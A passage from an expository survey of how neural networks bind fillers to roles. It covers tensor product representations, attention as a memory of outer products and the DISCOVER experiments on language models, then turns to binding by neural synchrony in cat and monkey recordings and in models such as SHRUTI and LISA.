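Circular convolution and entrywise multiplication both apply a fixed linear map to the outer product. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) therefore work with linearly transformed TPRs in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. These have the form *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*, where ⊗ is the tensor product, which for two vectors is the same as the outer product. The matrix *W* maps the sum to a vector of the required length, and *b* is a constant vector. All the major VSAs are special cases for suitable choices of *W*, the filler vectors *f*ᵢ and the role vectors *r*ᵢ.

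The linear map also makes it possible to apply the scheme to trained networks. A plain TPR of 127 numbers would need filler or role vectors with only one entry, because 127 is prime. A network that had learned a TPR could also have stretched, rotated or shuffled its coordinates, so the products would not be visible in individual units.

This generality makes a good fit harder to interpret. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit can't show which member of the family a network uses. The form also covers codes that don't bind systematically. If each filler and each role has its own unit, *W* can assign an arbitrary vector to every pair, which is a conjunctive code. If all fillers and all roles contain a constant entry of 1, the outer product includes copies of *f* and *r*. If *W* keeps these and discards the products, the result is the additive code, which loses the pairing. So experimenters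 have to show that the fitted code distinguishes sentences that differ only in who has which role, and that it predicts pairs they left out of the fitting.

### Attention as a memory of outer products

Attention scores each key *k*ⱼ against a query *q* and turns the score into a weight for the value *v*ⱼ. The usual weighting function, softmax, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that without softmax, the output is Σ *v*ⱼ(*k*ⱼ · *q*), which equals (Σ *v*ⱼ*k*ⱼᵀ)*q*. The sum in brackets is a TPR with values as fillers and keys as roles, and multiplying it by the query unbinds it. Models with this kind of attention, called linear transformers, can store the sum as a matrix and add one outer product per token, so their memory stays the same size however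 long the text is.

They also inherit the limits of a TPR. Schlag and colleagues point out that retrieval can't be free of error once the matrix holds more associations than the keys have dimensions. The model also can't replace pairs, only add them. If a text sets *x* to 5 and later to 7, a query for *x* returns the sum of the two values. To fix this, Schlag and colleagues have the model look up the value stored under the key before writing, then add only the difference between the new and old values, scaled by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes. With a scale of 1 and a key of length 1, the query now returns 7.

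Most language models do use softmax, at least in some of their layers, and it can suppress crosstalk. If the roles with a dot product of 0.6 serve as keys and the agent vector as the query, linear attention returns Ann plus 0.6 of Bob. Softmax turns the scores of 1 and 0.6 into weights of 0.60 and 0.40, which is hardly better. But if the model has learned queries ten times as long, the scores are 10 and 6 and the weights become 0.98 and 0.02. Softmax also requires the model to keep all keys and values separately, because it can't be computed from their summed outer products. The model's memory therefore grows with the text, and earlier pairs stay in it unchanged, so a model that reads *x* = 5 and then *x* = 7 has to determine which value is current.

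Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, extends the comparison to standard transformers, treating queries and keys as roles, values as fillers, attention as a soft form of unbinding, and the residual stream as the sum of the results. Dhayalkar expects the analogy to work best when keys are nearly perpendicular and attention concentrates on few tokens, and to fail when attention is spread out or a head serves several functions at once. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test these conditions on a model.

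The analogy explains retrieval better than it explains binding. A key and a value are paired because the model computes both from the same token's residual stream, so an earlier step has to bind the information, for example by copying "red" into the stream at "square". The head then passes on the filler without its role.

Several heads together could still build a TPR. Suppose that, at the full stop after "Ann helps Bob", one head attends to the agent and another to the patient. The heads write to the residual stream through their respective output matrices, *A* and *B*, so the stream receives *A*·Ann + *B*·Bob. For the reverse sentence, it receives *A*·Bob + *B*·Ann. The two sums differ unless *A* and *B* map the difference between the name vectors to the same vector. Each sum is a linearly transformed TPR in which each head stands for a role, although the network never computes an outer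 product of a role vector and a filler vector. McCoy and colleagues leave open how trained networks produce such representations.

### Can a constituent that isn't there cause anything?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, rejected Smolensky's solution. On the classical view, a complex symbol in thought can't occur without its parts, just as nobody can write down "Ann helps Bob" without writing down "Ann", so the parts are there to cause what happens next. In a TPR, only the units that hold the matrix *T* have to be active. The network may have used a vector for Ann to compute *T*, but that vector need not be active afterwards. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a vector that isn't there can't cause anything, so it can't explain why thought is systematic. A network could first unbind Ann's vector and then work with it, but a classicist would call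 that an implementation of a symbol system.

The identity matrix represents Ann as agent and Bob as patient, but it is also the sum of the outer products of (0.6, 0.8) with itself and (0.8, −0.6) with itself. The matrix alone does not determine which pair of outer products was added to form it.

Smolensky answers that the symbols and the causes belong to different levels of description. Units and weights cause the network's behavior, and symbolic descriptions are worth taking seriously because they capture much of what the units and weights compute. In his 1990 paper, removing the first item of a list is a mathematical relation between two patterns of activity, so the network doesn't have to find the item and remove it step by step. Philosophers disagreed about whether this is enough. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini uses the two levels to argue that connectionists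 can explain systematic representation without implementing a classical architecture. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* maintains that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that their conclusion survives Smolensky's counterexample and others like it.

The causal part of the objection looks weak. The voltage in a radio aerial is the sum of the signals from every station in range, and no part of the aerial holds just one of them. Yet a receiver tuned to one station plays that station, and goes quiet when its transmitter shuts down. Similarly, if later weights multiply *T* by the unbinding vector for the agent, the output changes with the agent's term but not with the patient's. The right description of the matrix in a given network therefore depends on what the later weights extract from it, which experimenters can find out by editing one term at a time.

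Fodor and McLaughlin have a stronger argument about systematicity, because a network need not have binding units for every pair. Smolensky himself describes Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense model as a tensor product from which its designers had discarded many of the units.

The psychologists Martin and Doumas (2019) raise a different objection in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*. They argue that a brain that bound by multiplication could not achieve the compositionality of human thought and language. The trouble may come from how the tensor product affects similarity, since the dot product of two bound pairs equals the dot product of their fillers times that of their roles. If the vectors for Ann and Bob are perpendicular, then the vectors for Ann as agent and Bob as agent are perpendicular too, even though both are agents. In an additive code, both would include the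 agent vector. A TPR can avoid this problem if the vectors for all names share a component, because unbinding with that component recovers the role regardless of who fills it.

### What to expect inside a transformer

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, treat the TPR as a hypothesis about language models and derive several predictions from it. One is that if a vector contains a TPR with little crosstalk, a linear probe should be able to recover the filler of a role, such as who the agent is, because unbinding a role is a linear operation. The summary vector of the vision transformer described earlier does not match this prediction, since a linear probe recovered almost none of the pairings from it.

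The TPR also predicts that replacing Ann with Bob as the agent will change the vector by *W*((Bob − Ann) ⊗ agent), whoever the patient is. Zhang and McCoy use this to explain why simple arithmetic on a network's vectors can complete analogies. A conjunctive code makes the same prediction, because it also adds up a separate term for each name-role pair. But the TPR further predicts that the terms for different pairs are related. With enough names, researchers should be able to estimate the name and role vectors from some of the pairs, and then predict the term for a pair they had left out.

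The same terms should also pass the editing test. Subtracting the term for Ann as agent and adding the term for Bob as agent should change only the answer to "Who helps?" McCoy and colleagues make this kind of edit in trained language models.

A model's errors could also help show which scheme it uses. In a plain TPR, crosstalk consists of the other fillers in the same structure, so a model should tend to confuse Ann with Bob rather than with someone not in the text. This confusion should be more common when the two roles are similar or the vector holds many pairs. In a VSA with unrelated roles, the leftovers from other pairs look like random noise, so a model should be no more likely to confuse Ann with Bob than with anyone else.

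All of this applies only to vectors that hold more than one pair. If a transformer keeps one pair per token, errors should instead come from attending to the wrong token. The best place to look for a TPR is therefore a token whose vector summarises the text before it, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

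## Testing for role-filler products inside language models

The products in a TPR may not be visible in a network's individual units, so researchers test for them by writing a formula that tries to build equivalent vectors from fillers and roles. They replace the network's own vectors with these and see whether the network still gives the right answers. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues introduced the method for small networks in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018). In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended it to large language models under the name DISCOVER.

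### How DISCOVER works

Take a small network that reverses lists of letters, so that C A R T becomes T R A C. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, receives only this vector and writes out the reversed list, so the vector must hold both the letters and their order. DISCOVER tests how it does so in four steps:

1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule for describing any input as a set of fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters, and the roles could be "first", "second" and so on.
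2. Fit the formula *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b* to the encoder's vectors. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix *W* and the constant vector *b* until the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's. The network itself doesn't change.
3. For lists that played no part in the fitting, give the decoder the formula's vector instead of the encoder's.
4. Count how often the decoder still writes the whole list correctly.

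For a new list, the formula uses only the letters and their roles, not the encoder's vector. It also can't imitate every network, because its vectors must satisfy equations that a trained network's vectors need not satisfy. With roles that count from the left, for example, CAT − CO + BO = BAT, because the terms for C in first place and O in second place cancel out.

### Networks that rearrange letters

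McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes, which describe C A R T as follows.

| Role scheme | C | A | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| From the right | 4th from last | 3rd from last | 2nd from last | last |
| From both ends | 1st and 4th from last | 2nd and 3rd from last | 3rd and 2nd from last | 4th and last |
| Neighbours | between start and A | between C and R | between A and T | between R and end |
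| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

Ten networks were trained to reverse lists. Roles that count from both ends scored at least 99.98 per cent on every network. Roles that count only from the right did nearly as well, while roles that count only from the left did badly, which makes sense for a task that starts with the last letter. The control, a bag-of-words scheme that gives every letter the same role and so amounts to adding up the letters, failed.

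Other networks copied lists or interleaved them, taking letters alternately from the start and the end. McCoy and colleagues used four architectures, including a transformer whose decoder could use only the vector at the first position. Counting from both ends scored at least 97.3 per cent on average for every combination of task and architecture, while the bag of words always did badly on these networks. The bag of words did much better on networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, so the method can detect that a network has little need of order. The number of roles doesn't explain the results, since the neighbour scheme has 729 roles and did worse than counting from both ends, which has 21.

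In the ordinary transformer, each vector held only one letter and its position. A sum is enough to represent a single pair, and the formula also covers additive codes, so the good fit is not evidence that the transformer used products. Only the networks that pack a whole list into one vector need a code that keeps several letter-position pairs distinct.

The method's early results on ordinary sentences were discouraging. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues applied it to four networks that turned sentences into vectors, and the bag of words fitted the vectors nearly as well as any other scheme. They suggested that these networks stored the words plus some incomplete information about structure. They also tested a small network that read lists of digits in both directions, and none of the six schemes they tried fitted it. This network may have used roles they hadn't thought of, or it may have had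 no systematic code, since it got only 83 per cent of its lists right.

### Full stops in seven language models

Causal masking makes the full stop the first token whose vector can hold information about the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues examined full stops in seven open-weight language models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. They first trained a separate small transformer to write out the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone. It recovered every simple sentence of the type "The spy helped the poet", so a single vector in a language model can hold information about who did what to whom. Counting only word-for-word matches, it also recovered most lists of three to five nouns and, in most cases, more than half of a set of longer sentences with varied grammar.

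The next test replaced the real vectors with the formula's. With roles for subject, verb and object, the small transformer again recovered every simple sentence. For lists, roles that counted position from both ends worked about as well as the real vectors. Using the preceding noun as each noun's role worked much worse, although that scheme had 301 roles instead of 12. An additive code could not have produced these results, because it loses the pairing between roles and fillers.

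For the longer sentences, roles based on word position did better than grammatical roles such as "adjective of the object". McCoy and colleagues suspected this was because the small transformer had to write the words in order. They trained new ones to write out the sentence's grammatical structure instead, but roles based on word position still did better. The full stop seems to store something closer to "second word" than to "subject".

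A transformer that the experimenters added did all this reading, so the language models themselves might never use the information in their full stops.

### Replacing a model's view of its input

To test whether a language model uses such structure, McCoy and colleagues let GPT-OSS-20b do the reading. They gave it six tasks:

- solving arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3
- choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises
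- predicting the output of a short Python program
- turning a sentence into the passive
- putting a sentence into the present tense
- turning a sentence into a question

Each prompt began with the same text, which contained instructions and at least one worked example. The researchers replaced the vector of every prompt token after this text, at all 25 layers, with one from a fitted formula. GPT-OSS then answered from these vectors.

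In the simplest role schemes, each token's vector represents only that token and its position. In the richest, the vector also represents every earlier token, and each role names both positions, as in "subject noun, as represented at the verb". The richest scheme, with grammatical or other task-specific positions, did best on all six tasks. Its accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic. The schemes with one role-filler pair per token did worse, so the vectors in GPT-OSS hold information about several tokens at once.

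In the formula, each earlier token adds its own term to a vector, and that term doesn't depend on the other tokens. A vector that already contained the result of 3 × −4 would fit the formula poorly, because the result depends on both numbers. GPT-OSS can still do the multiplication later, since it computes the vectors for its answer itself. The experiment therefore concerns how the model represents a problem and doesn't establish how the model solves it.

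Taken alone, this experiment's results could also be explained without products, because each word has its own token. A sum of word and position could bind the two there, and later steps might read from that token instead of unpacking a vector that holds several pairs.

### Editing one constituent at a time

The formula also lets experimenters test whether a network uses the individual pairs. They turn Q M Z into Q M U by subtracting the term for Z in third place from the network's own vector and adding the term for U in third place. McCoy and colleagues made 1,000 such edits for each small network they tested on letter sequences, and nearly all had the intended effect.

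They tried 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. On average, 90.3 per cent of the edits succeeded, meaning the model answered as if it had received the edited input. The table shows some of the results.

| What changes | Edit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | Change a number: −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Filler | Change a letter in a Python list | 99% |
| Filler | Change which function the program calls | 95% |
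| Filler | Change which variable the function receives | 96% |
| Role | Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Role | Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Role | Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Role | Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Role | Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

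Most of these rates are above the average, so some of the other kinds of edit must have worked less well.

One role edit changes only which noun an adjective modifies, turning "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists." Moving a relative clause can also require a verb in the answer to change from singular to plural, and GPT-OSS makes that change. The edits can't work by altering a built-in position code, because GPT-OSS adds no position vectors to its residual streams. It uses position only to rotate queries and keys, so it must have learned the role information that the edits change.

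A full edit changes every vector that should contain the pair. To replace "spy" with "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", it changes the vectors at "spy" and at every token after it. McCoy and colleagues also tried local edits, which changed only the vectors at the edited word. These worked almost as well as full edits for replacing a filler, but much less well for changing a role. GPT-OSS apparently gets a word's identity mainly from that word's own token, while information about how the words fit together is spread over many tokens. This is evidence against the idea that each token simply carries a sum of its word and position, because a local edit should then be enough to change a role.

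An edit that moves an adjective might only change its place in the word order. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences like these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian"
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian"

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the last noun takes it from fifth place to eighth. But in the first sentence it moves to the object of the verb, and in the second it moves from the object of the verb to the noun after "behind". If only word order mattered, an edit made for one sentence should work on the other. Edits succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time on the sentences they were made for. When the experimenters swapped the edits between sentences, 12 of the 16 success rates were 7 per cent or lower. The other four, all for sentences with relative clauses, were between 38 and 61 per cent. GPT-OSS therefore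 represents grammatical positions, but with relative clauses it seems to mix them with word order.

### Products or a table of pairs

A conjunctive code could pass all the tests described so far. It also adds up a separate term for each role-filler pair, so experimenters could still subtract one term and add another. DISCOVER's formula can fit such a code perfectly if the matrix *W* acts as a table with an unrelated entry for each pair.

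Research on the board game Othello shows how easily a TPR can fit a code of this kind. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves from 20 million game transcripts. The transcripts contained no mention of a board, yet earlier work had found that the model's vectors record the state of all 64 squares. Lee and colleagues treated the squares as roles and their possible states (empty, current player's piece, opponent's piece) as fillers. Their probe converts the model's vector into a small matrix *B* and scores each pair of square *s* and state *c* as *r*ₛᵀ*B* *f*꜀.

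This probe identified the states of the squares with 99 per cent accuracy. It had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for a set of separate linear probes. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probes to about the same size with a standard method that doesn't separate squares from states, accuracy fell to 85 per cent. They also used the probe to edit the board inside the model, and the model's predicted moves then matched the rules for the edited board almost without error.

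But the same probe also reached 99 per cent accuracy on artificial vectors built by giving every combination of square and state its own random vector. This code is purely conjunctive, so the probe's accuracy on OthelloGPT is no evidence that the model builds its code from separate vectors for squares and states.

The vectors that the probe learned for the squares are more informative. With OthelloGPT, about 60 per cent of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board, far more than with the artificial code. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24 per cent for the artificial code. OthelloGPT therefore uses related codes for neighbouring squares, which a table of unrelated entries would not produce. Lee and colleagues still decline to say that the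 model itself represents the board as a TPR.

### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

New pairs can be predicted from old ones only if the code is systematic, because a table could hold any entry for a new pair. McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted the formula on lists that left out certain pairs, such as C in third place, and then scored it on lists that contained at least one of them. The network itself had already trained on these pairs, so they were new only to the formula.

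They compared the scores with the best result possible if the network used a table. Suppose a six-letter list contains three letter-place pairs that were not used to fit the formula. The other three letters are in known places, so the remaining letters can fill the empty places in 3! = 6 ways, and a guess is right one time in six. In general, the chance is 1/*n*! for *n* missing pairs, which is a half for two pairs and less than 1 per cent for five.

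Nearly all the networks clearly beat this baseline when the lists or sentences contained several missing pairs. The exceptions were one of the small letter transformers and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues reported full-stop scores with five missing pairs for three of the language models, all between 86 and 90 per cent. With two missing pairs, GPT-OSS scored 94 per cent on the logic task and 100 per cent on the coding task and the three grammar tasks.

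Some of these scores depended on a change to the fitting procedure. McCoy and colleagues added a penalty for each dimension that the filler and role vectors use, which discourages giving every pair an independent entry. Without the penalty, the three grammar tasks still reached 100 per cent, but the three full-stop scores were zero, even though ordinary fits to full stops work well. A good ordinary fit is therefore compatible with a table of independent entries, and the evidence against such a table comes from the withheld pairs. The penalty can't create the regularity by itself. When McCoy and colleagues built artificial networks with and without systematic binding, the formula predicted missing pairs only for the networks with systematic binding.

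Arithmetic was different even with the penalty, which raised the score for two missing pairs from 8 to 43 per cent, still below the baseline of 50. GPT-OSS may represent digits less systematically than words, but the test is also harder for digits. There are only ten, and the experimenters withheld three from each position. The remaining seven may be too few to work out how a position changes a digit's vector, whereas the grammar tasks provide many more nouns for each role.

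The results count strongly against a purely conjunctive code for most of these tasks, because such a code provides no basis for predicting a missing pair. A network could still combine a systematic code with separate entries for some common pairs. The test also doesn't show that a network can handle pairs missing from its own training. Its code may be regular only for combinations in its training data, which would fit the many experiments in which networks fail on new ones.

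### Four methods from one formula

If vectors in language models follow the formula, the formula should also explain why other ways of studying these vectors work. Zhang and McCoy fitted it to sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician" in three language models and three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector for uses such as search. They then used the fitted formula to build four standard tools without training them separately.

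The first was a linear probe. They approximately reversed the matrix *W*, unbound a role and compared the result with each filler vector. For the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, this constructed probe identified the subject in every test sentence, while an ordinary trained probe did so in 99.8 per cent. For ModernBERT, another embedding model, the constructed probe identified the subject in 89.6 per cent of sentences and the trained probe in 99.3 per cent.

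They also used the formula for analogies, calculating how replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" should change a sentence's vector. These calculated changes led to the right sentence at least as often as differences between the models' own vectors did.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. Researchers use it to look for concepts without specifying them in advance. Zhang and McCoy built one with a feature for each pair, such as "actor as subject", and on average it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the vectors.

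The last tool was activation patching. The models had to complete a passive sentence such as "the student will be seen by the", after an earlier sentence identified who would see the student. Adding the formula's predicted difference to a vector had nearly the same effect as replacing the vector with one from another prompt. The two sets of effects had a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models.

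These matches alone aren't evidence for products over a table. All four tools need only a separate term for each pair, and the fitted vectors had more dimensions than there were words and roles, so the formula could have given every pair an independent entry. In a more informative test, Zhang and McCoy left out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. For the embedding models, the formula still explained 95 per cent of the variation in sentences that contained the missing pairs, compared with 97 per cent for other sentences.

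Their small networks also show why a linear probe's failure is weak evidence against a TPR. For one network that reversed lists, the formula's vectors led to the right output 99.96 per cent of the time, but a trained linear probe identified the first item only 59 per cent of the time. In these fits, *W* compresses 4,096 products into 256 numbers, and a linear probe can't always undo that. The vision transformer could therefore still use a compressed TPR, even though a linear probe failed on its summary vector.

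### What the experimenters supply

Researchers must supply the roles that DISCOVER uses. For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues wrote rules that assigned a role to every token in each task. In arithmetic, for instance, a number's role includes which operators have come before it, because these affect the order of calculation. The researchers had therefore partly analysed the problem before fitting the formula. A good fit means that the model's vectors vary regularly with these roles, though the model may divide up the problem differently.

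A scheme can also fit a network even if it contains information the network doesn't use. For example, roles that count from both ends will fit a network that counts only from the left, because the formula doesn't have to use the extra information. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they aim to show that networks use some TPR, not to identify which one. For the same reason, they don't try to determine whether a network uses a plain TPR or one of the vector symbolic architectures that the formula also covers.

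The materials leave Jackendoff's problem of two, one of the older demands on binding, largely untested. The problem concerns sentences that mention the same kind of thing twice, such as a little star and a big star. The letter lists could contain repeats, but the noun lists never did, and the sentences in GPT-OSS's three grammar tasks never repeated a noun, verb or adjective.

### Approximate symbols or exact symbols with noise

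Under eliminativism, one would expect no reusable code for a word, so the results on withheld pairs are hard to reconcile with that view. They do less to settle whether the network runs a symbol system (implementationalism) or only approximates one (limitivism). McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, partly because of an odd result with the longer sentences. Their small transformer recovered 71 per cent of these sentences from the real full-stop vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, but 96 per cent from the formula's vectors, even though it was trained only on the real ones.

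They conclude that the real vectors follow the role-filler structure imperfectly, and that the formula provides a clean version of it. This is plausible, because the small transformer had never received vectors from the formula and was unlikely to process them so well unless it already used the same structure in the real ones.

But the formula also has an advantage over GPT-OSS, because it builds each vector from the correct words in their correct roles. If GPT-OSS has lost an adjective by the time it reaches the full stop, or retains only a faint trace of it, the formula restores it at full strength. The rise from 71 to 96 per cent therefore doesn't show that the real vectors contained the missing information.

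It is also unclear how the real vectors differ from the fitted ones. In Zhang and McCoy's three language models, the formula failed to explain between 26 and 36 per cent of the variation in the full-stop vectors. Some of this variation could come from unrelated content, such as predictions about the next sentence, added to an exact code for the current one. An implementationalist could treat that content as noise, like electrical noise in a computer. Limitivism would gain more support if a word's code depended on the words around it, so that "clever" had a slightly different code beside "spy" than beside "poet". Experimenters could check whether the unexplained part of a vector depends on such combinations.

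McCoy and colleagues also point to the edits in GPT-OSS, which would always succeed in a perfect symbol system but succeeded only 90.3 per cent of the time. Errors in the fitted formula would also lower this figure, even if the model's own code were exact. Limitivism holds that networks come closer to symbol systems as some condition becomes more ideal. McCoy and colleagues leave the condition open, but their candidates include more training, larger networks and less noise. Measuring how far the edits fall short of 100 per cent in models of different sizes, or at different points in training, would show whether the gap shrinks.

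## Binding by timing in brains and oscillating networks

Conjunctive codes and tensor products both record a pairing in how active each unit is. Neurons can also vary in when they fire. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, Christoph von der Malsburg (1981) proposed that the brain uses this timing for binding. Neurons that respond to features of the same object would fire at the same moments, and neurons that respond to different objects would fire at different moments. He argued that existing theories had no way to express a relation between active cells, such as two cells representing parts of one object.

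Each neuron then carries two signals. Its firing rate depends on how well the scene matches the feature it responds to, and the exact timing of its spikes (brief electrical pulses) shows which group it belongs to. A neuron for "red" can fire in time with the neuron for "square" now and with the neuron for "circle" a moment later, so the brain doesn't need a separate neuron for red squares or red circles.

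Suppose neurons fire in a repeating cycle of 25 milliseconds. To represent a red square and a blue circle, the neurons for red and square fire at the start of each cycle, and the neurons for blue and circle fire 12 milliseconds later.

| | at 0 ms | at 12 ms | whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| square | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| blue | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| circle | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For a blue square and a red circle, "red" and "blue" swap times. The last column stays the same because it is the ambiguous sum that a plain feature code produces, but the other two change. Timing splits that sum into two, each describing a single object.

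Those two columns are also a tensor product representation, with each object's features as the filler and the moments as the roles. Unlike "agent" or "first letter", these roles have no meaning of their own and only tag which items are bound together, whatever the items are. If the blue circle fired first and the red square second, the pattern would represent the same scene.

### Recordings from cats

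Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues reported the best-known evidence for this idea in 1989. They recorded from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats, where groups of neurons at many sites responded to a moving bar with bursts of spikes about every 25 milliseconds, a rhythm of around 40 cycles per second. Neurons at sites some 7 millimetres apart respond to different parts of the visual field, so the experimenters could stimulate both sites with one object or with two. They compared three displays:

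- one long bar that crossed both parts of the field
- two separate bars that moved in the same direction
- two separate bars that moved in opposite directions

The two sites fired in synchrony most strongly for the long bar, less for the bars that moved together, and least for the bars that moved apart. In all three cases a bar moved through each site's part of the visual field, so the synchrony seemed to depend on whether the pieces formed one object. Shadlen and Movshon (1999) wrote in *Synchrony Unbound* that this was perhaps the single finding that brought the hypothesis to prominence.

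### Variables that fire in rhythm

Cognitive scientists soon used timing to bind fillers to roles. Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde built a reasoning network called SHRUTI, described in 1993. When the network represents "John gives Mary a book", the node for John fires together with the node for the giver, Mary's node with the recipient's, and the book's node with the gift's. The three pairs fire one after another within each cycle.

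A rule in SHRUTI is a set of fixed links between roles. The rule that people own what they receive links "recipient" to "owner" and "gift" to "thing owned", and each link makes the second node fire in time with the first. "Owner" starts to fire in time with Mary, and "thing owned" in time with the book. The network has inferred that Mary owns the book, although none of the links refer to Mary or to books. This is the kind of operation over variables that Marcus demanded, and it works for any filler whose node can keep firing in rhythm.

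Timing alone does not distinguish two events of the same kind. For "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally", the "lover" node would have to fire in time with both John and Bill, and the "loved" node in time with both Mary and Sally. The firing pattern would then not show whether John loves Mary or Sally. Features such as "John-agent" have the same problem. SHRUTI handled this by using a small number of copies of each relation, so it could represent only a few events of one kind at a time.

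John Hummel and Keith Holyoak's model of analogy, LISA (1997), represents roles and fillers as patterns over shared units for features such as "human", "male" and "emotion". For "John loves Mary", the units for John fire together with those for the lover role, and then the units for Mary fire together with those for the loved role. The "human" unit fires both times. If LISA also has "Bill loves Sally" in memory, the lover units help activate Bill while John is active, and the model learns that John corresponds to Bill. A firing pattern disappears when the firing stops, so LISA uses timing only for currently active propositions and stores long-term bindings in a conjunctive code, with a separate unit for each role-filler pair.

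### How many groups fit into a cycle

If a cycle lasts *T* milliseconds and two groups must fire at least *δ* milliseconds apart to stay distinct, the cycle has room for about *T*/*δ* groups. Shadlen and Movshon assume a cycle of 25 milliseconds and a precision of 5 to 10 milliseconds, which allows between two and five groups. The window of about 3 milliseconds that von der Malsburg suggested in 1981 would allow eight. If two groups drift to less than *δ* apart, they merge. Their features remain but the pairing is lost, which would result in an illusory conjunction.

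In SHRUTI, this limit applies to entities. Each entity takes up one moment even if it fills several roles, as when Mary is both recipient and owner. Shastri and Ajjanagadde put the maximum at about ten entities. In LISA, the limit applies to role-filler pairs, each of which takes up its own moment, and Hummel and Holyoak allowed for about four to six pairs. Supporters saw these small numbers as evidence for the theory, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Shadlen and Movshon concluded from the same numbers that the brain would gain little information from the scheme.

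### Do brains bind this way?

Shadlen and Movshon's most general objection is that synchrony could at most signal which features belong together, without explaining how the brain works this out. When several arrows overlap in a picture, two edges can be in line and have the same colour but belong to different arrows. Working out which arrow each edge belongs to takes information about which surface is in front, and each neuron in primary visual cortex responds to too small an area to provide it. This is a gap in the theory rather than evidence against it, and tensor products have the same gap, since they specify how to store a pairing but not how to find it.

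The objection about reading the code is more damaging. Shadlen and Movshon calculate that if a neuron had ten inputs, each firing ten times a second, four spikes would arrive within 5 milliseconds of one another by chance only about once a second, so a neuron that responded to such coincidences would be a useful detector of synchrony. But a real cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each one it sends, so nearly every incoming spike coincides with others. And if a neuron did respond only when the red and square neurons fired together, it would be a "red square" neuron, which the theory was meant to avoid.

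They also found the cat data limited. The 1989 paper showed the effect of the three displays between sites 7 millimetres apart in only two cases. The long bar also stimulated the neurons between the two sites, and these could have synchronised the sites through ordinary local connections. Singer's group and some others found rhythmic firing in about half of their recordings, but most laboratories found it in 2 to 5 per cent. The animals were anaesthetised, so nobody knew what they perceived.

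Supporters could answer with a 1996 study in which Andreas Kreiter and Singer found that neurons in awake monkeys also synchronised more for one bar than for two bars of different orientations. Other researchers showed that people can pick out a figure from its background when the only cue is that its parts change at the same time. Andreas Engel and colleagues, in *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (1999), argued that timing was a plausible solution to at least some binding problems. Shadlen and Movshon replied that in the experiments with people, the timing came from the display. When a difference in orientation already separated the figure from its background, changing the timing of the parts did not affect what people saw.

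Later experiments have mostly counted against binding by synchrony. Palanca and DeAngelis, in *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005), used partly hidden objects and found that spike synchrony in a motion-sensitive brain area depended little on how the features were grouped. Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, reviews a more direct test, in which monkeys had to trace one curve with their attention and ignore another. Neurons responding to the same curve were no more synchronised than neurons responding to different curves, and in one of the three monkeys they did not synchronise at all. Synchrony at around 40 cycles per second also fades over a few millimetres of cortex, whereas the neurons that respond to a giraffe's head and legs can be centimetres apart. Mark Histed and John Maunsell used light to trigger extra spikes in the visual cortex of mice,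 and the mice detected them equally well whether the spikes came in a short burst or were spread over 100 milliseconds.

Roelfsema, who published evidence for synchrony in the 1990s, now argues that the brain binds features by raising firing rates. When an animal attends to an object, neurons in many areas that respond to its features fire more strongly, which marks those features as one group. In the curve-tracing task, the increase began near the start of the curve and spread along it. Kirchberger and colleagues found causal evidence in mice. When they silenced the visual cortex just after its first response, the mice could still detect a striped patch on a grey background but could no longer separate a figure from a textured background.

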